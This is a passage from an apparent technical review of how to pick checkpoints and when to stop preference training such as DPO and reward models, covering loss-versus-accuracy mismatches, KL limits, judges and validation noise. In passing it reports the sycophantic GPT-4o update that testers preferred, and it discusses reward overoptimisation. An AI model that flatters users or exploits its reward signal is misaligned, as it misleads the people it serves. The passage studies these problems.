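The loss can also be misleading when models learn by imitating examples. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes three versions of a language-model agent with similar held-out loss curves, each reaching its minimum near step 600. One version did best on four benchmarks at that step, but the other two did best at step 1,396, the end of the planned four epochs. The researchers ran the benchmarks on only four checkpoints of each version, so performance may have peaked at other steps. For a separate DPO stage,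 they chose checkpoints by held-out accuracy instead of loss. The mismatch also occurs outside language models, and *Don't stop me now* (2026) examines the same choice between loss and target metric for ordinary classifiers.

Held-out accuracy ignores the size of the score gaps between responses, so training can continue while the ranking improves. It therefore doesn't detect inflated scores, which matter once a reward model is used to train a language model. When a language model is trained directly on preferences, held-out accuracy can also fail to detect collapsing text. In the *ECHO* runs, for example, ranking accuracy and win rate had a correlation of −0.78.

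*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a variant of this rule. It picks the checkpoint with the largest share of validation pairs on which training raised the chosen answer's log-probability per token relative to the rejected answer's. Because this share measures change rather than the final ranking, it can be 100% while the model still ranks every pair wrongly. Ties go to the checkpoint whose accuracy improved more, and remaining ties to the one with the larger average change. Ties are common when there are few validation pairs, and the last tie-break favours the more confident model.

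A limit on KL divergence stops training once the model has moved a set distance from the reference model. It requires prompts and generated answers but no labels, so it is useful when labels are scarce. Tang and colleagues found that quality peaked at a similar divergence under every loss, which also supports using such a limit. However, KL divergence measures only how far the model has moved, so a model that writes better answers and one that repeats a single token can have the same value. Developers also need other evidence to set the limit, and the rule does not apply to training a separate reward model, which generates no answers.

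An outside judge, a person or another model, compares answers that the trained model writes. This catches collapsed text and overoptimisation, but misses flaws that the judge doesn't notice or even likes, such as excessive length. For example, test users preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Using one judge to choose among many checkpoints also mildly optimises against that judge. A reward model only produces scores, so developers must use them to select answers or train a model before a judge has anything to compare.

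### Why DPO losses at different β are not comparable

The DPO loss depends on β and the log-ratio gap Δ only through their product. A gap of 100 at β = 0.01 and a gap of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, even though the first gap is twice as large. Kruzhilov shows how much the loss can hide by comparing pairs of runs with the same product of β and learning rate. The table gives the values after six epochs, with the smaller-β run first in each pair.

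| Data and model | β | Held-out DPO loss | KL from the reference, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.521 and 0.522 | 0.81 and 0.28 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.662 and 0.659 | 0.72 and 0.12 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.583 and 0.585 | 0.085 and 0.008 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.661 and 0.659 | 4.06 and 1.33 |

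The final losses differ by at most 0.003, while the KL divergence differs by a factor of 3 to 10. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, the two loss curves are nearly identical from the first epoch. HH-RLHF is a partial exception, because its held-out losses are up to 0.03 apart early in training and meet only at the end.

Kruzhilov explains the overlap with the reasoning behind his stopping gap. When β times the learning rate is fixed, both runs at first widen Δ at about the same speed. The run with the larger β reaches a large score gap z = βΔ sooner, so its gradient fades sooner. The other run then catches up in z, but with half the β it needs twice the Δ to do so. He presents this as an approximation, since it treats the network's sensitivity to its parameters as constant.

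The model trained with β = 0.01, which had drifted further, produced worse text than the one trained with β = 0.02. On AlpacaEval 2, with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the judge, the length-corrected win rate on UltraFeedback was 48.6% at β = 0.01 and 62.4% at β = 0.02. The β = 0.01 model also followed slightly fewer checkable instructions on the IFEval benchmark, 78.2% against 79.8%. Held-out loss gave no reason to prefer the β = 0.02 model, even though it did better on both benchmarks.

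Choosing β by the lowest loss can even reverse the ranking of runs. As β approaches zero, the loss approaches 0.693 whatever the model has learned, so a run with a small β can look barely trained. Checkpoints within one run remain comparable because β stays the same. Values from different loss functions aren't directly comparable either. With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, for example, the loss cannot fall below 0.325 even for a perfect model.

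To compare runs, Kruzhilov uses either his normalised loss or the log-sigmoid loss on held-out pairs, computed with β = 1 and no reference model. The second measure is a poor guide to when to stop training. In his HelpSteer3 sweep it ranged from 9.9 to 13.9, far above the 0.693 that results from giving both answers equal probability, because misranked answers often differ by many nats and β = 1 doesn't shrink those differences. It was also lowest in the runs with the highest KL divergence, so a developer who minimised it would tend to pick the model furthest from its reference. On UltraFeedback, the run that drifted further from its reference produced worse answers.

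### Weight decay and training speed

Weight decay limits scores throughout training by adding a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights. Suppose we instead penalize the gap z directly, adding 0.5 · z² to the total loss of each pair in the example with A, B, C and D. The best gap between A and B, which have 1,000 labels, falls only from 1 to 0.995. The best gap between C and D falls from infinity to 0.40, the solution of σ(−z) = z. In a linear model, large gaps require large weights, so weight decay also reduces the gaps, though indirectly.

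In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues adjusted the strength of this penalty to keep the validation loss 10% to 50% above the training loss. In some tasks they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. If the ratio of validation loss to training loss rises above 1.5, the model is fitting its training labels much better than new ones and needs a stronger penalty. If the ratio falls below 1.1, the penalty may be preventing the model from learning. In the *LatentCP-DPO* runs, the ratio was 2.1 after four epochs and 6.4 after eight, so by this rule they would have needed stronger regularisation well before the end.

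However, the ratio doesn't measure how good the model is. With a training loss of 0.5, a validation loss of 0.75 satisfies the rule, even though predicting a probability of 0.5 for every pair would give a lower loss. Developers who use the rule should also check the validation loss itself.

When a model fits its labels faster, the best point to stop training comes earlier. In *HAF-RM*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two output layers, one that produces the score and one that predicts the next token. They kept the usual loss on the first layer and added a DPO loss on the second. Even with a weight of 0.1 on the DPO loss, the model reached a given loss in a fraction of the usual time. It also overfitted sooner, and they concluded that the method needs early stopping.

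The best stopping point for one training method therefore can't be assumed to suit another. Liu and colleagues trained for 3,200 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.1 to 5.9 passes through each dataset, depending on its size. They then tested the checkpoint with the highest validation reward. If "reward" means the answers' scores or the gap between them, this rule favours checkpoints with inflated values, because doubling every positive score or gap doubles the reward without improving any ranking. Their method's average accuracy on five datasets was 74.1% with Phi-2, compared with 69.5% for standard training. The gain with the Mistral models is harder to interpret because the method also used three times the learning rate of standard training.

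### Noise in small held-out sets

All rules based on held-out labels become unreliable when labels are scarce. With 200 held-out pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 · 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes 2,100 pairs. Comparing two checkpoints on the same pairs helps a little, because only the pairs they disagree on affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 20 of the 200, that difference still has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

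Picking the best of many checkpoints by measured accuracy tends to overstate how accurate it is. Liu and colleagues evaluated each run 40 times. If 40 equally good checkpoints had independent errors on 200 pairs, the best one would look about 7 points better than it is. Successive checkpoints make similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but the selected checkpoint's accuracy should still be measured on pairs that weren't used to select it.

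The held-out loss gets noisier as the score gaps grow. On 200 pairs at 70% accuracy, its standard error is 0.03 if every gap is 1 and 0.19 if every gap is 6. With the larger gaps, a few confidently misranked pairs determine whether the loss curve appears to rise.

The pairs may also not be independent of each other. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, so 200 pairs can come from as few as six prompts. If developers split such data by pair instead of by prompt, the same answers appear in training and in the held-out set, and the model can seem to generalise when it has only memorised them.

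Holding out more labels leaves fewer for training. Cross-validation reduces this conflict. With 1,000 labels, developers can train five times, holding out a different fifth each time, and then train once more on all 1,000 for the number of steps that worked best. The combined accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors on random samples of the data, held out 1/e (37%) of the data for each, and averaged the predictors' normalised outputs. Sampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of a large dataset anyway, so holding out validation data may not have reduced their training data any further.

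### Stopping early or changing the loss?

Most of the experiments that come closest to comparing early stopping with a changed loss had other purposes. In the TL;DR runs by Pipano and colleagues, stopping DPO after one epoch did at least as well as switching to SquaredPO. In Agarwal and colleagues' long training run, stopping at the early peak in summary quality would have avoided the later collapse under the log-sigmoid loss.

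These results make early stopping look better than it would be in practice, because the best stopping point was chosen afterwards from a judge's verdicts. A developer who relies on a noisy held-out set will often miss that point. With a loss that keeps quality steady for longer, a developer who misses it loses less quality, even if the loss's best checkpoint is no better.

A short, fixed training budget can bias a comparison the other way, by favouring whichever loss learns fastest. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model to prefer shorter solutions, using 800 examples and 50 steps for their own loss, LCPO. On the MATH-500 benchmark, LCPO shortened answers by 52%, DPO by 33% and SimPO by 11%, with accuracies within one point of each other. The researchers describe LCPO as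 better than SimPO early in training, so part of its lead may come from faster learning and might shrink with more steps.

Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison so far between standard and iteratively smoothed labels. Early stopping alone did not prevent overoptimisation in their experiments, although they used a very weak KL penalty.
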